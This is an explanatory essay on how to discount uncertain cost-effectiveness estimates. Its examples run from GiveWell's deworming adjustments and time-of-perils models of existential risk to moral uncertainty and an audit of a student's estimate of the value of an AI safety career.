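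It later replaced those round numbers with more specific ones. The table shows the main values behind a January 2023 grant. They come from GiveWell's *Evidence Action's Deworm the World Initiative* (2023) and the documents that explain the model.

| Adjustment | What it allows for | Value | Benefit without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicability | A perfect repeat of the trial would probably find a smaller effect | 0.13 | 7.7 times as large |
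| Worm burden | Children in the programme have fewer worms than those in the trial | 0.05 to 0.21, by place | 5 to 20 times as large |
| Decay | The gain in income may fade with age | 0.90 | 1.1 times as large |

Together, these factors leave 0.6 to 2.5 percent of the benefit found in the trial, a 40- to 170-fold cut, so the old hundredfold discount was about the right size. GiveWell also makes smaller adjustments. For Nigeria, it raised the one for possible misappropriation from 1 to 5 percent because independent surveys in some states usually covered only one of the two yearly rounds of treatment. After all these adjustments, deworming still came out at 7 to 35 times as cost-effective as giving people cash, because treating a child costs only about a dollar.

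The 13 percent for replicability looks like a flat discount, but GiveWell calculated it by shrinkage. Cohen, in *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay*, explains that before seeing the trial, staff would have expected deworming to raise incomes by about 1 percent. The trial's 10.9 percent moved their best guess only to 1.4 percent, and 1.4 is 13 percent of 10.9. If we treat 1.4 as a simple weighted average, the trial has a weight of about 4 percent:

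0.04 × 10.9 + 0.96 × 1 = 1.4.

GiveWell's method was less formal, but its equation has the same structure as the two-term formula. Most of the 1.4 percent comes from what staff would have believed without the trial. The 13 percent is not the chance that the trial is right.

When Cohen repeated the calculation for each survey separately, the larger effects received harsher discounts.

| Years after treatment | Effect measured | Adjustment | Effect GiveWell would use |
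|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23.4% | 0.07 | 1.6% |
| 15 | 18.5% | 0.08 | 1.5% |
| 20 | 6.6% | 0.19 | 1.3% |

The measured effects are changes in the logarithm of income or consumption, which are slightly smaller than the percentage changes for the larger effects. Multiplying them by a flat 13 percent would have given 3.0, 2.4 and 0.9 percent, preserving the steep decline. Shrinkage removes most of that decline because GiveWell treats the high early figures as mostly noise.

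GiveWell added the decay adjustment after McGuire, Dupret and Plant, of the Happier Lives Institute, pointed out that GiveWell had assumed a constant effect for 40 years even though the measured effects fell. They first calculated that accounting for the decline would cut cost-effectiveness by 60 to 70 percent, then revised this to 10 to 30 percent after Cohen argued for a higher starting value. GiveWell put a 50 percent chance on the decline being real, so it cut its cost-effectiveness estimate by about 10 percent.

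The worm burden adjustment varies most from place to place. GiveWell's *Summary of 2020 Worm Burden Model* describes a downward adjustment for every current programme, because infections were exceptionally common during the trial, partly due to El Niño. The model counts only moderate and heavy infections, and treats a heavy one as four times as bad as a moderate one. The adjustment is better understood as a measure of how much of the trial's effect should carry over elsewhere than as a probability that the trial applies there.

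None of these discounts covered the problem that later mattered most in Kenya, which was the model's assumption that without GiveWell's money, children would face the same risk of infection as before the programmes began. After years of treatment, the share of Kenyan children with intestinal worms had fallen by 82 percent, from 32.3 to 5.8 percent. In 2023 Kenya had the highest estimate in the grant, at 35 times cash. If the benefit had fallen in proportion to infections, the estimate would have been about 6 times cash, below GiveWell's threshold of 10. That figure is too low, because infections could return if treatment stopped. GiveWell (2025) announced a final year of funding for Kenya and said that deworming was no longer a high priority.

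GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025), a review of earlier grants in India, also found that estimated cost-effectiveness depended heavily on what would have happened without the grants. Crediting the charity with the whole rise in treatment coverage would make the grants about 25 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's benchmark, but GiveWell's best guess was 8 times. The review did not revisit the assumptions about income, so those discounts did not change.

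### Counting the same doubt twice

GiveWell defines replicability as the share of the effect that a perfect experiment would find under the same conditions. Differences between the trial and today's programmes should therefore be counted only in the worm burden adjustment. Without that definition, someone might count the same difference twice, by lowering the replicability factor because few places have as many worms as the trial did and then applying the worm burden adjustment as well.

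AI risk estimates rarely come with careful definitions. Suppose an estimator would put a risk at 40 percent if an argument were sound and 5 percent if it were not, and thinks the argument is equally likely to be sound or unsound. The overall probability is then 22.5 percent. When asked for a probability, the estimator may well give about that figure, having already allowed for doubts about the argument. Multiplying it by 0.5 "because the evidence is weak" counts those doubts again and lowers the estimate to about 11 percent.

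An estimator can check whether a probability in the table already includes some discount for weak evidence by asking whether it would be higher if the argument were known to be sound. In the example programme, an estimator might set D at 0.02 partly because methods that work on today's AI may fail on later systems. But C already covers that possibility. If D would be 0.2 for research that did apply, the estimated benefit is ten times too low.

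Kaas points out that shrinkage carries the same danger. A careful source may already have moved its published estimate toward a sceptical prior. A reader with the same prior should then leave the estimate alone, and one with a different prior should adjust only for the difference. In the earlier example, shrinkage gave a result of 2 times the benchmark. Shrinking that result again gives 1.07 times, which removes almost all of the evidence's effect.

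### When the work might do harm

Multiplying a benefit by factors between 0 and 1 can shrink it but never make it negative. A table of only such factors therefore treats wasted money as the worst possible outcome. But safety research might do harm, either by making AI systems easier to sell and so speeding up dangerous AI, or by giving developers false confidence. Karnofsky argued that extra money for MIRI could do harm, because he thought its approach to building safe AI was unnecessarily dangerous.

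If the possible help and harm are equally large, and the chance of helping is q, the net factor is

q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1.

If q, the probability that the project helps, falls from 0.7 to 0.6, the factor falls from 0.4 to 0.2, which halves the expected benefit. A further fall to 0.5 reduces the expected benefit to zero. The elasticity of the expected benefit with respect to q is 3.5 at 0.7 and 6 at 0.6, whereas every factor in an ordinary product has an elasticity of 1. If the possible harm is twice as large as the possible help, q has to exceed two thirds for the expected benefit to be positive.

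The second term of the formula for unsound arguments can also represent harm. Suppose that, in the example programme, research that doesn't apply raises the risk by 0.1 percent of its original level because developers rely on it anyway. The expected fraction removed is then 0.1 × 0.02 − 0.9 × 0.001, or 0.0011 instead of 0.002. An increase of only 0.22 percent would cancel the benefit, because the research is nine times as likely not to apply as to apply.

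Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares charitable causes, includes the chance of harm in its cross-cause model. By one user's account, the default settings for a small project on AI misalignment give a 96.4 percent chance of no effect and, if there is an effect, a 70 percent chance that it is good. These adjustable assumptions imply a 2.52 percent chance of doing good and a 1.08 percent chance of doing harm. If the good and the harm would be equally large, the net factor is 1.44 percent, and counting only the good outcomes would overstate the benefit by 75 percent. Lowering the chance that an effect is good from 70 to 60 percent would halve the net factor to 0.72 percent, as would raising the chance of no effect from 96.4 to 98.2 percent.

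The logarithmic methods used earlier fail once a result can be negative, because negative numbers have no real logarithm. A simulation still works if it draws the direction of the effect separately from its size and averages the results on the ordinary scale. When q is close to one half, finding out whether the work helps or harms may be much more useful than a better estimate of the effect's size.

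## How should uncertainty about what is at stake be discounted?

If the future that safety research protects would contain more misery than happiness, preventing a catastrophe does harm, and the value discount (F in the example programme) becomes negative. F can also exceed 1, because it compares what the catastrophe would destroy with what the estimator has chosen as full value. An estimator who takes the lives of everyone now alive as full value, and then decides that later generations matter too, may need an F of 10 or 1,000.

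F usually has to cover several doubts. The loss might not be permanent, since survivors could rebuild. People who don't yet exist might count for less than people who do, or not at all. And the future might be bad. Suppose an estimator gives an 80 percent chance that the loss would be permanent, gives future people three quarters of the weight of present ones, and thinks the future has a 90 percent chance of being good and a 10 percent chance of being equally bad. The last doubt contributes a factor of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so F is 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.48, close to the programme's 0.5. If the chance of a good future were 60 percent, F would be 0.12, and at 40 percent it would be −0.12.

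A future can also be good and still fall far short of what was possible. *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays from the research group Forethought, multiplies the chance that humanity survives by the value of the future if it does. In an invented example, a 90 percent chance of survival and a future worth 30 percent of the best possible one give an expected value of 27 percent of the best. Guaranteeing survival would add 3 percentage points, while making the future as good as possible would add 63. Both factors have an elasticity of 1, but survival has much less room to increase. This doesn't show that improving the future is any easier than ensuring survival.

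### The same risk in every century

How much a catastrophe would destroy depends on how long humanity would otherwise last, which itself depends on the risk. Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski developed a simple model of this, which Thorstad extended in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) and *High risk, low reward* (2023).

Suppose each century of human existence is worth v, the risk of extinction is r in every century, and nothing after extinction has any value. If humanity survives this century, it gets v for this one, (1 − r)v in expectation for the next, and so on:

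v + (1 − r)v + (1 − r)²v + … = v/r.

Surviving is therefore worth 5 centuries if the risk is 20 percent and 1,000 centuries if it is 0.1 percent. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by f × r, which is worth

f × r × v/r = f × v.

Halving the risk is worth half a century, whether the cut is from 20 to 10 percent or from 2 to 1 percent. A very worried person and a fairly relaxed one should value it equally, because the worried person also expects humanity to die out soon from something else.

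If the work instead removes a fixed number of percentage points, it is worth less when the risk is higher. Removing one point is worth 0.01 × v/r, which is 5 percent of a century's value when the risk is 20 percent and 50 percent when it is 2 percent. Thorstad concludes that many people in this debate may have been arguing for the other side. Ord had made much the same point in *The Precipice*.

Multiplying a risk by separately estimated stakes hides this connection. In the example programme, the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10 percent. Suppose other dangers add another 10 percentage points and both risks stay at that level in every century. Doubling B doubles the programme's reduction in risk, but it also raises the total risk per century from 20 to 30 percent. The value of surviving therefore falls from 5v to 3.3v, and the programme's benefit rises by only a third. If AI were the only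 danger, doubling B would not change the benefit.

Thorstad tried several ways to defend the intuition that high risk makes the work more valuable. If each century's value grows in proportion to its number, so that the tenth is worth ten times the first, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 0.5v at a 20 percent risk and 50v at 0.2 percent. If value grows with the square of the number, the figures are 4.5v and about 50,000v. Growth makes the work more valuable in every case, but most of all for people who think the risk is low. Even removing a tenth of the risk from all future centuries at once is worth only 0.56v if the risk starts at 20 percent.

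### The time of perils

Many people who worry about existential risk think humanity is passing through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a time of perils, when its power to destroy itself has outgrown its ability to control that power. They expect the risk to fall and stay low once humanity learns to manage dangerous technologies.

If the risk is 20 percent this century and 0.1 percent in every later one, surviving this century is worth v/0.001, or 1,000v. Removing a tenth of this century's risk adds 2 percentage points to the chance of survival and is worth 20v. Under a constant risk of 20 percent, the same reduction is worth 0.1v. The difference shrinks if the dangerous period lasts longer.

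| Centuries at 20 percent before the risk falls to 0.1 percent | Value of removing a tenth of this century's risk |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20v |
| 2 | 16v |
| 5 | 8.3v |
| 10 | 2.8v |
| 20 | 0.4v |
| The risk never falls | 0.1v |

If only this century is dangerous, the benefit of averting this century's risk is proportional to that risk, as intuition suggests. If five centuries are dangerous, the benefit is greatest when the risk in each is about 20 percent. Above that, the benefit falls because humanity is less likely to survive the later dangerous centuries.

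Someone who gives the one-century version a credence of just 1 percent, and constant risk the other 99 percent, should value the work at

0.01 × 20v + 0.99 × 0.1v = 0.299v.

The time of perils supplies 0.2v of this, or about two thirds, though the estimator is almost sure that it is false.

The programme's F of 0.5 can be read in the same way. If full value is 1,000v, F is 1 under the time of perils hypothesis and 0.005 under constant risk, where surviving is worth only 5v. Even odds between the two give an F of 0.5025. With 1 percent credence in the time of perils hypothesis, F is about 0.015, and the programme's benefit falls from 0.00003 to 0.0000009. If full value were set at 5v instead, even odds would give an F of 100.5.

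The 90 percent range used earlier for F, 0.1 to 1, spans a factor of 10, but these two pictures of the future differ by a factor of 200. Widening the range to match would raise F's share of log variance from 11 to 39 percent, above D's share of 29 percent.

### Thorstad's three corrections

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad calculated how much such assumptions matter in published estimates. *Ethics* published the paper in 2024 as *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. Ord replied to all three criticisms in comments on a forum post of the paper under its original title.

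The criticism about cumulative risk concerns a calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. If a billion people live on Earth at any given time for another billion years, about 10¹⁶ people will have lived. Bostrom inferred that lowering the risk of catastrophe by one in 100 million would save 100 million lives in expectation. Thorstad answers that this holds only if the reduction applies to the total risk over the whole billion years. To have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, humanity would need a risk below about 2 in a million per century, roughly 100,000 times lower than a risk of 20 percent per century.

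Ord accepts the arithmetic but says that the work Bostrom was evaluating doesn't have to reduce the risk that far itself. There only has to be some chance that the risk will fall that far anyway, and he suggests that one in a million would be enough. Relatives of the nautilus have lasted 500 million years, so such low rates do occur in nature. Ord's reply is a good answer to the charge that Bostrom needed an enormous effect. But a one in a million chance of the billion-year future would also reduce Bostrom's 100 million lives to 100, unless even larger futures are possible. Ord himself puts the probability much higher.

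The criticism about background risk concerns a study by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of a $250 billion programme that would cut the risk of biological catastrophe by 1 percent. They assumed that humanity would otherwise last a million years with a population of ten billion. Thorstad added a constant risk from all causes, then assumed that the programme cuts the biological risk only in this century. The table shows the cost per year of life saved, using two of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's methods for estimating how often biological catastrophes happen.

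| Assumption | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | $31 to $1,600 | $18 to $50 |
| Total risk of 1% per century | $30 to $1,500 | $18 to $50 |
| Total risk of 1%, and the programme works only this century | $3,000 to $150,000 | $1,800 to $5,000 |
| Total risk of 20% per century | $12,500 to $625,000 | $7,100 to $20,000 |
| Total risk of 20%, and the programme works only this century | $60,000 to $3.1 million | $35,000 to $100,000 |

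At a risk of 20 percent, background risk raises the cost about 400-fold, and limiting the effect to this century raises it another fivefold. Global health charities save a year of life for about $100, so these increases can easily reverse the comparison.

Ord replied that this was hardly different from the criticism of Bostrom, since both depend on risk staying high. He thought a million years, about a typical species' lifespan, was a reasonable guess. A 1 in 400 chance of lasting as long as the nautilus would be enough to put the average above a million years. He was more interested in a footnote where Thorstad observes that Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the frequency of catastrophes and the length of the future separately, although the two are strongly negatively correlated, which is the averaging error described earlier.

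Critics object that estimates of future population often assume the Earth will stay full. The philosopher William MacAskill imagined ten billion people per century for 500 million years, or 5 × 10¹⁶ lives. But fertility has fallen below replacement in most rich countries. If it settles worldwide at 1.66 births per woman, one projection is that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, over a million times fewer than in MacAskill's scenario.

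Even in Christian Tarsney's very optimistic model of space settlement, the case for long-term projects depends on how fast the population grows. Tarsney found that a speculative long-term project beats a reliable short-term one if the risk of extinction is below about 1.3 percent per century. When Thorstad assumed that settlers spend a thousand years filling each planet before moving on, the threshold fell to about 0.15 percent.

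Ord thinks the number of people a place can support is a decent rough guide to its long-run population, and that adding permanent decline as a possibility would barely change the expected value. Even if decline had a 90 percent chance, the average would fall only tenfold. Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, similarly argues that giving a huge population a 1 percent chance reduces the expected value by only a factor of 100. He also allows a 10 percent chance that near-zero risk is achievable, and a 10 percent chance of surviving long enough to reach it. Together these reduce the expected value by another factor of 100, which he thinks still leaves a large expected value when estimates of the future population run to 10⁵² people.

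### How much credence does safety deserve?

These replies dispute the probability of a long, safe future, not Thorstad's arithmetic. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell argues that even a 1 percent chance of extremely high stakes makes the expected stakes high. Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, objects that his opponents offer little argument for the 1 percent figure.

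The largest estimates rely on versions of the time of perils hypothesis that combine four claims: the risk is 10 or 20 percent this century, it will drop within a few centuries, it will drop by four or five orders of magnitude, and it will then stay low for a million years or more. Thorstad sees no obvious reason to put the probability that all four are true near 1 percent rather than 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻¹⁵. He says anyone can invent a scenario with vast stakes, such as a future in which everybody must listen to Christmas carols forever. Most such scenarios must have tiny probabilities because they exclude one another.

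Keeping the risk low might be hard, too. If one generation faces a one-in-ten risk, about 100,000 later generations would have to face no risk to bring the average risk per generation down to one in a million.

Yetter-Chappell answered that he was explaining how expected value works and his 1 percent was only an illustration. Thorstad's published work had called the case for the time of perils inconclusive, which is not enough to dismiss the hypothesis. Yetter-Chappell also finds the hypothesis far more credible than an eternity of carols.

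Both sides are partly right. A weak case for the time of perils does not justify leaving it out, but the result depends heavily on the credence it receives. At a credence of 1 in 1,000, the version in which risk falls to 0.1 percent accounts for a sixth of the work's value, and at 1 in 10,000 about 2 percent. A more extreme version would add more at the same credence. If risk fell to 1 in 100,000 per century, removing a tenth of this century's risk would be worth 2,000v, so a credence of 1 in 10,000 would add 0.2v, as much as a 1 percent credence in the milder version. The estimator therefore needs a separate credence for each version, with lower credences for stronger claims. The answer depends largely on how fast the credence should fall, and the sources on both sides give little guidance on that.

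### Growth, persistence and Rethink Priorities' model

*The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán's report for Rethink Priorities, presents a more detailed version of the model. This version uses years instead of centuries and combines four patterns of risk with five patterns of growth. Risk may stay constant, fall after one time of perils, rise again in a second such period (the report calls these periods great filters), or decay gradually. Value may stay constant, grow with the first, second or third power of time, or follow a logistic curve, which rises steeply and then levels off.

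The table shows the value of removing one ten-thousandth of the yearly risk for five years. The unit is one year of the world as it was in 2023.

| Pattern of risk | Constant value | Linear growth | Quadratic growth | Cubic growth | Logistic growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.0027 | 0.025 | 0.34 | 180 |
| Time of perils | 0.0089 | 0.91 | 182 | 54,600 | 8,620 |
| Two great filters | 0.0073 | 0.74 | 147 | 44,100 | 6,990 |
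| Gradual decay | 0.0005 | 0.0031 | 0.033 | 0.56 | 203 |

The largest figure is about 100 million times the smallest. A second dangerous period lowers the results by only about a fifth, so the work can be valuable even if the time of perils isn't humanity's last crisis.

Growth and risk can't be discounted separately, because the effect of growth depends on the risk. Moving from constant value to cubic growth, a rough model of a civilisation spreading through space, multiplies the result by about 700 under constant risk and by about 6 million in the time of perils. (The report's summary gives 11 million, which doesn't match its table.) Cubic growth adds little if humanity is likely to die out before it has spread far.

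The report also varies how long the work's effects last, which it calls persistence. With constant risk and value, effects that last 50 years are worth 47 times as much as those that last one year, but extending them from 50 to 2,000 years multiplies their value by only another nine. Muñoz Morán doubts that many actions reduce risk for more than 50 years, because politics and technology change and somebody else would often have done the same thing later.

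The long-run risk matters even more than persistence. In the report's worked example, the risk after the dangerous period is 0.01 percent a year. At that rate, humanity has about one chance in 10⁴³ of lasting another million years. Lowering the annual risk tenfold would multiply the time-of-perils figure by nearly 10 if value stays constant and by nearly 10,000 if it grows cubically. Nobody has data that could distinguish a risk of 0.01 percent a year from one of 0.001 percent. Muñoz Morán warns readers not to rely much on any particular number from the model. The model is more useful for showing which assumptions matter.

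### Leaving out the distant future

Counting only the next few generations avoids most of these questions. Rethink Priorities did a separate analysis that valued only people living in the next 120 to 180 years. It compared malaria nets and campaigns for farmed animals with twelve hypothetical $100 million projects to reduce existential risk.

In the analysis, a project that removes 1.6 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) of existential risk per billion dollars saves about 188 years of healthy life per $1,000, ten times as many as malaria nets. Projects that remove 0.2 to 0.8 basis points per billion dollars are roughly comparable with nets. So reducing existential risk can look worthwhile without any assumption about the distant future, if money can buy a large enough reduction.

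The example programme's invented numbers are generous. Its reduction of 0.00006 for $10 million equals 60 basis points per billion dollars, and Rethink Priorities calls its own imaginary projects implausible when their expected reductions are 55 basis points or more per billion dollars.

Some moral questions remain even with a short horizon. With Rethink Priorities' estimates of how much hens can feel, campaigns against cages are worth the equivalent of 1,132 healthy human years per $1,000, more than any of the nine risk projects the group doesn't call implausible. With much lower estimates for hens, the figure is 73, and the campaigns beat only the two weakest projects. Leaving animals out of an estimate gives them a weight of zero, though this assumption is usually unstated.

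### Moral uncertainty as a factor

Someone who is 50 percent confident that future people matter should set F above 0.5, because killing everyone alive is terrible even if later generations count for nothing. Setting F to exactly 0.5 assumes that a catastrophe would be no loss at all on the alternative view. This is the same mistake as multiplying by the chance that an argument is sound and leaving out the case where it isn't.

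Choosing that value requires comparing moral views. Suppose a donor is 90 percent confident that only present people count and 10 percent confident that all future people count equally. The donor has two options.

| | Value if only present people count | Value if future people count equally |
|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets | 3 | 3 |
| Safety research | 1 | 1,000 |

Averaging the views' estimates, weighted by the donor's confidence in each view, gives 3 for nets and 100.9 for research. Research would still score higher if the donor's confidence that future people count were only 1 percent, and would score lower only if that confidence were below about 0.2 percent. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the view with the largest numbers, even though the donor probably rejects it.

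The average also assumes that both columns use the same unit. That is reasonable here, because both views count lives and can be given the same value for saving one person today. It is much less clear how to compare either of them with a view based on duties, such as a duty to repair past injustices. Multiplying all of one view's numbers by 1,000 changes none of its recommendations, but it can greatly change the average. Some philosophers doubt that there is a correct exchange rate between such views.

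In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Ord defend averaging where such comparisons are possible. Where they aren't, the book proposes rescaling the views so that every view's values vary by the same amount across the options. In the donor's case, the gap between nets and research is then the same size on both views, so nets win by 90 to 10. The objection is that rescaling also erases real differences in stakes, because a view on which the options hardly differ gets as much influence as one on which they differ enormously. Adding another option can also change the result.

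A simpler proposal is to follow whichever view seems most likely, which again favours nets. This ignores cases where the options are nearly equal in value on the most likely view but not on another. The result also depends on how the donor counts views. If the donor divides the present-people view into ten versions, each with a 9 percent probability, the future-people view becomes the most likely at 10 percent.

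Other philosophers imagine a parliament in which each view has delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain over what to do. The donor might end up giving 10 percent of the money to research. The compromise is appealing, and no view can take over just by claiming enormous stakes. But the result depends on the bargaining rules, which philosophers have not agreed on.

These methods can recommend opposite choices from the same beliefs, so reporting a single F leaves both a choice of method and a moral judgment unstated. An estimator can instead omit F, report the programme's 0.00006 reduction in risk, and give the value of that reduction separately for each moral view. Readers who reject one view, or the way of combining them, can still use the rest of the estimate.

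## When can such an estimate guide a decision?

In 2026 a first-year university student who was choosing a career estimated that one more AI safety researcher would do as much good as a donation of about $5.1 million a year to GiveWell's top charities. The student concluded that anyone who couldn't give that much would do more good by going into research. One of the inputs turned out to be badly wrong, but the student published enough of the working for others to check how much the estimate depends on it.

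### Auditing the career estimate

| Factor | Default | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe | 0.75% | Credited to Samotsvety, a group of successful forecasters |
| Fall in that risk each time total research effort doubles | 5% | A forum reader's suggestion of 5 to 10% |
| The new researcher's share of the field's work | 1.7 of 15,000 researcher-years | 3.6 years of work, adjusted because juniors produce less |
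| Counterfactual share | 30% | The student's judgment |
| People at stake | 90 billion | People alive now, plus later generations at a discount |
| Cost of saving a life by donating | $4,000 | GiveWell's range of about $3,000 to $5,500 |

The 90 billion matches the 8 billion people alive today plus half of 165 billion future births. The 165 billion comes from dividing 3.3 billion births per generation by a 2 percent chance per generation that something other than AI ends humanity. The student halved that figure because survivors might recover from an AI catastrophe.

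The student estimated that the whole career was worth $13.6 million, or 3,400 lives at $4,000 each. The student then valued each donated dollar at 74 cents, because AI might soon end poverty anyway or kill the people the donation saved. Matching the career would therefore take $18.4 million in donations, or $5.1 million for each of the 3.6 years.

Although the student did not state it, these figures also imply that the whole field would remove about 15 percent of the risk. Saving 3,400 of 90 billion lives in expectation means that the career has about a 1 in 26 million chance of preventing the catastrophe, and the factors multiply to that only with a reduction of this size. Three doublings at 5 percent each would remove roughly that much.

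In a pure product, halving one factor should halve the result. The student reports that lowering the risk from 0.75 percent to the superforecasters' 0.38 percent lowers the answer to about 2.5 million dollars a year, which is the right proportion. The student also reports that lowering the effect of each doubling from 5 to 3 percent lowers the answer to 1 million, but the answer should be about 3 million, or 1.5 million if the lower risk is still in place. Compounding over several doublings can't explain the gap, because it would make the fall slightly smaller. Either the calculator changes something else at the same time, or the reported figure is wrong or very loosely rounded.

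The larger mistake was in the first row of the table. A member of Samotsvety pointed out that the group's 2022 estimate was 25 percent and that none of its forecasters had gone as low as 0.75. The student had used a language model to find sources and had probably not checked this one. A forecast of when advanced AI would arrive, attributed to the same group and dated January 2026, was actually from 2023. The student added a correction but left the estimate unchanged, and warned that other numbers were probably wrong too.

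Changing only the first row, to 25 percent, raises the answer 33-fold, to about 170 million dollars a year. The original calculation no longer represents what a respected group of forecasters believes, but it still shows what follows from a risk of 0.75 percent. That is a defensible sceptical assumption, because it lies between the superforecasters' 0.38 percent and the 3 percent from subject experts in the same tournament. The error made the answer too low, so it does not undermine the student's claim to have found a lower limit.

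The claim that the estimate is a lower limit holds only if every factor in it is also a lower limit. Nobody has measured how much doubling research effort reduces the risk, as the student acknowledges, and the true figure could be far below 5 percent. The student also argues that rejecting the conclusion requires several sceptical beliefs at once, but one sufficiently sceptical belief is enough. For someone who could donate $50,000 a year, research stops being the better choice if each doubling removes less than about 0.05 percent of the risk. Readers of the estimate also raised the possibility that safety research does more harm than good, in which case the other factors only determine how much harm it does.

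### Break-even analysis

Break-even analysis starts from the decision and calculates how wrong an estimate would have to be to change it. The $50,000 donor doesn't need to know whether the career is worth $5 million or $1 million a year.

At $4,000 per life, the example programme's $10 million would save 2,500 lives if it went to GiveWell's charities instead. If full value means the lives of the 8 billion people now alive, the programme must achieve at least 2,500 / 8,000,000,000, or 0.00000031, of full value to match that. The estimate of 0.00003 is about 96 times this threshold. The exact cost per life matters little, since the ratio is 72 at $3,000 and 132 at $5,500.

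Dividing each factor by 96 gives its break-even value when the other five stay where they are.

| Factor | Central value | Break-even value | Low end of 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: dangerous AI is built | 0.5 | 0.0052 | 0.3 |
| B: it causes a catastrophe | 0.2 | 0.0021 | 0.02 |
| C: the research applies | 0.1 | 0.0010 | 0.02 |
| D: fraction of risk removed | 0.02 | 0.00021 | 0.001 |
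| E: counterfactual share | 0.3 | 0.0031 | 0.1 |
| F: value discount | 0.5 | 0.0052 | 0.1 |

No factor reaches its break-even value within its range. D comes closest, and it is also the factor that could most plausibly be 96 times too high, because much research achieves nothing. If D stands for a small chance of solving the whole problem, its break-even value is about 1 in 4,800. E could also be that low if another group is about to publish the same results. A half-percent chance of anyone building dangerous AI is much harder to believe.

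Several smaller errors are a more realistic danger than a single enormous one. The programme falls below break-even if D and B are both at the low ends of their ranges, and narrowly below if D is paired with C or F instead. It falls to break-even if all six factors are about 2.1 times too high, which could easily happen if the person who chose them wanted the programme to go ahead. Allowing for a common cause behind B, C and D, as in the earlier example of easy and hard worlds, already reduces the margin from 96 to about 35.

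A 96-fold correction is within the range of GiveWell's cuts to the deworming result, so a funder who thinks the programme's evidence is weaker than that from a 20-year trial should not take much comfort from a margin of 96.

In the lognormal model, about 86 percent of the distribution lies above break-even. If the ranges are right, this is the probability that a perfect investigation of the six factors would show the programme to be worth funding, not the probability that the programme would work.

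This limits what an investigation is worth. If the programme is below break-even, learning this lets the funder move the $10 million to malaria nets and gain the difference. Averaged over the distribution, the gain is about 7.5 percent of the grant, or $750,000. Spending $2 million to refine the estimate would therefore be a waste, even though the estimate's range spans a factor of more than 1,000. The average gain would be much larger if the estimate were close to break-even.

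### Which alternative?

All of this assumes the funder's alternative is global health. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* distinguishes three questions that people often confuse when they put a price on reducing existential risk: how much saving everyone would be worth, how much to pay before malaria nets become the better buy, and how cheaply a funder can reduce the risk. Its author once valued good headphones at between $6,000 and $100,000 for their effect on his work and health, but he would not pay $6,000 for a pair because excellent ones cost less than $500.

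The last two questions give very different break-even values. Reducing a risk to 8 billion people by one basis point (0.01 percentage points) saves 800,000 lives in expectation. If malaria nets save a life for $4,000, the reduction is a better use of money than nets when it costs less than $3.2 billion. The essay also supposes that everyone who funds work on existential risk spent all their money and brought the risk to zero. That would cost about $5.4 million per basis point, with a range of $1.5 million to $13 million, and a funder should be eager to fund any work that reduces risk at that price.

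At the other extreme, the essay imagines a project that employs 10 to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years and reduces the risk from 100 percent to zero. Its cost, about 3 billion dollars per basis point of risk removed, serves as an upper limit, because work that costs more per basis point would not solve the problem even if all of humanity worked on it.

Before the value discount, the example programme reduces risk by 0.6 basis points for 10 million dollars, or 16.7 million per basis point. That is far below the upper limit but three times the price at which, according to the essay, funders would be eager. So the programme could be a much better buy than malaria nets and still be a worse buy than other safety research. The career estimate had the same limitation, since some readers pointed out that a donor could fund AI safety instead of GiveWell's charities and might then need far less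 than 5 million dollars a year to match the career's impact.

### When the chance of success is tiny

The example programme has about a 1 in 16,700 chance of preventing a catastrophe. Some people refuse to act on chances that small, however large the stakes, and compare arguments for doing so to Pascal's mugging, the puzzle about the threatening stranger. Yudkowsky, who coined the name, has complained that people now use it for any charitable appeal with high stakes, even if the chance of success isn't low.

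A decision about whether to work on AI safety should depend on the chance that you avert a catastrophe. People in the field often reply that the chance of catastrophe is not tiny, but *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (Thornley, 2026) shows why this is not enough. Thornley imagines a stranger who says there is a 50 percent chance that everyone will go to hell, and who promises to prevent it in return for your wallet. Even if you accepted the 50 percent, you would keep your wallet, because handing it over almost certainly makes no difference. Thornley thinks the chance of making a difference is high enough in AI safety, because the outcome is still open and almost anyone is only a few acquaintances away from the people making the decisions.

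The relevant number for the example programme is therefore 0.00006, not 0.1. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* argues that there is nothing strange about acting on chances of one in a million, because people routinely guard against risks that small. It gives the example of aviation, where an engine failure causes a fatal crash on at most about one flight in a million. A pilot could usually skip a briefing or a training session without consequences, but we admire pilots who prepare anyway.

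Philosophers have proposed very different cut-offs below which a probability can be ignored. In the eighteenth century the Comte de Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. Bradley Monton has more recently suggested about 1 in 2 quadrillion. At the extreme, Nick Bostrom has argued that reducing risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percent could still be worth more than billions of present-day lives if there is even a 1 percent chance of a vast future civilisation.

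| Chance of making the difference | |
|---|---|
| All safety research, as implied by the career estimate | 1 in 900 |
| Buffon's cut-off | 1 in 10,000 |
| The example programme | 1 in 16,700 |
| The career, with a 25% risk of catastrophe | 1 in 800,000 |
| Risks that people routinely guard against | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| The career, with a 0.75% risk of catastrophe | 1 in 26,000,000 |
| Monton's cut-off | 1 in 2,000,000,000,000,000 |
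| Bostrom's illustration | 1 in 100,000,000,000,000,000,000 |

Correcting the mistake about Samotsvety would move the estimate for the career across the one-in-a-million threshold. It's also unclear why a single career is the right thing to measure. The student's figures give the whole field a 1 in 900 chance, and the career is a small part of the field. A commenter on Thornley's post similarly argued that the many actions open to people together add up to a significant change.

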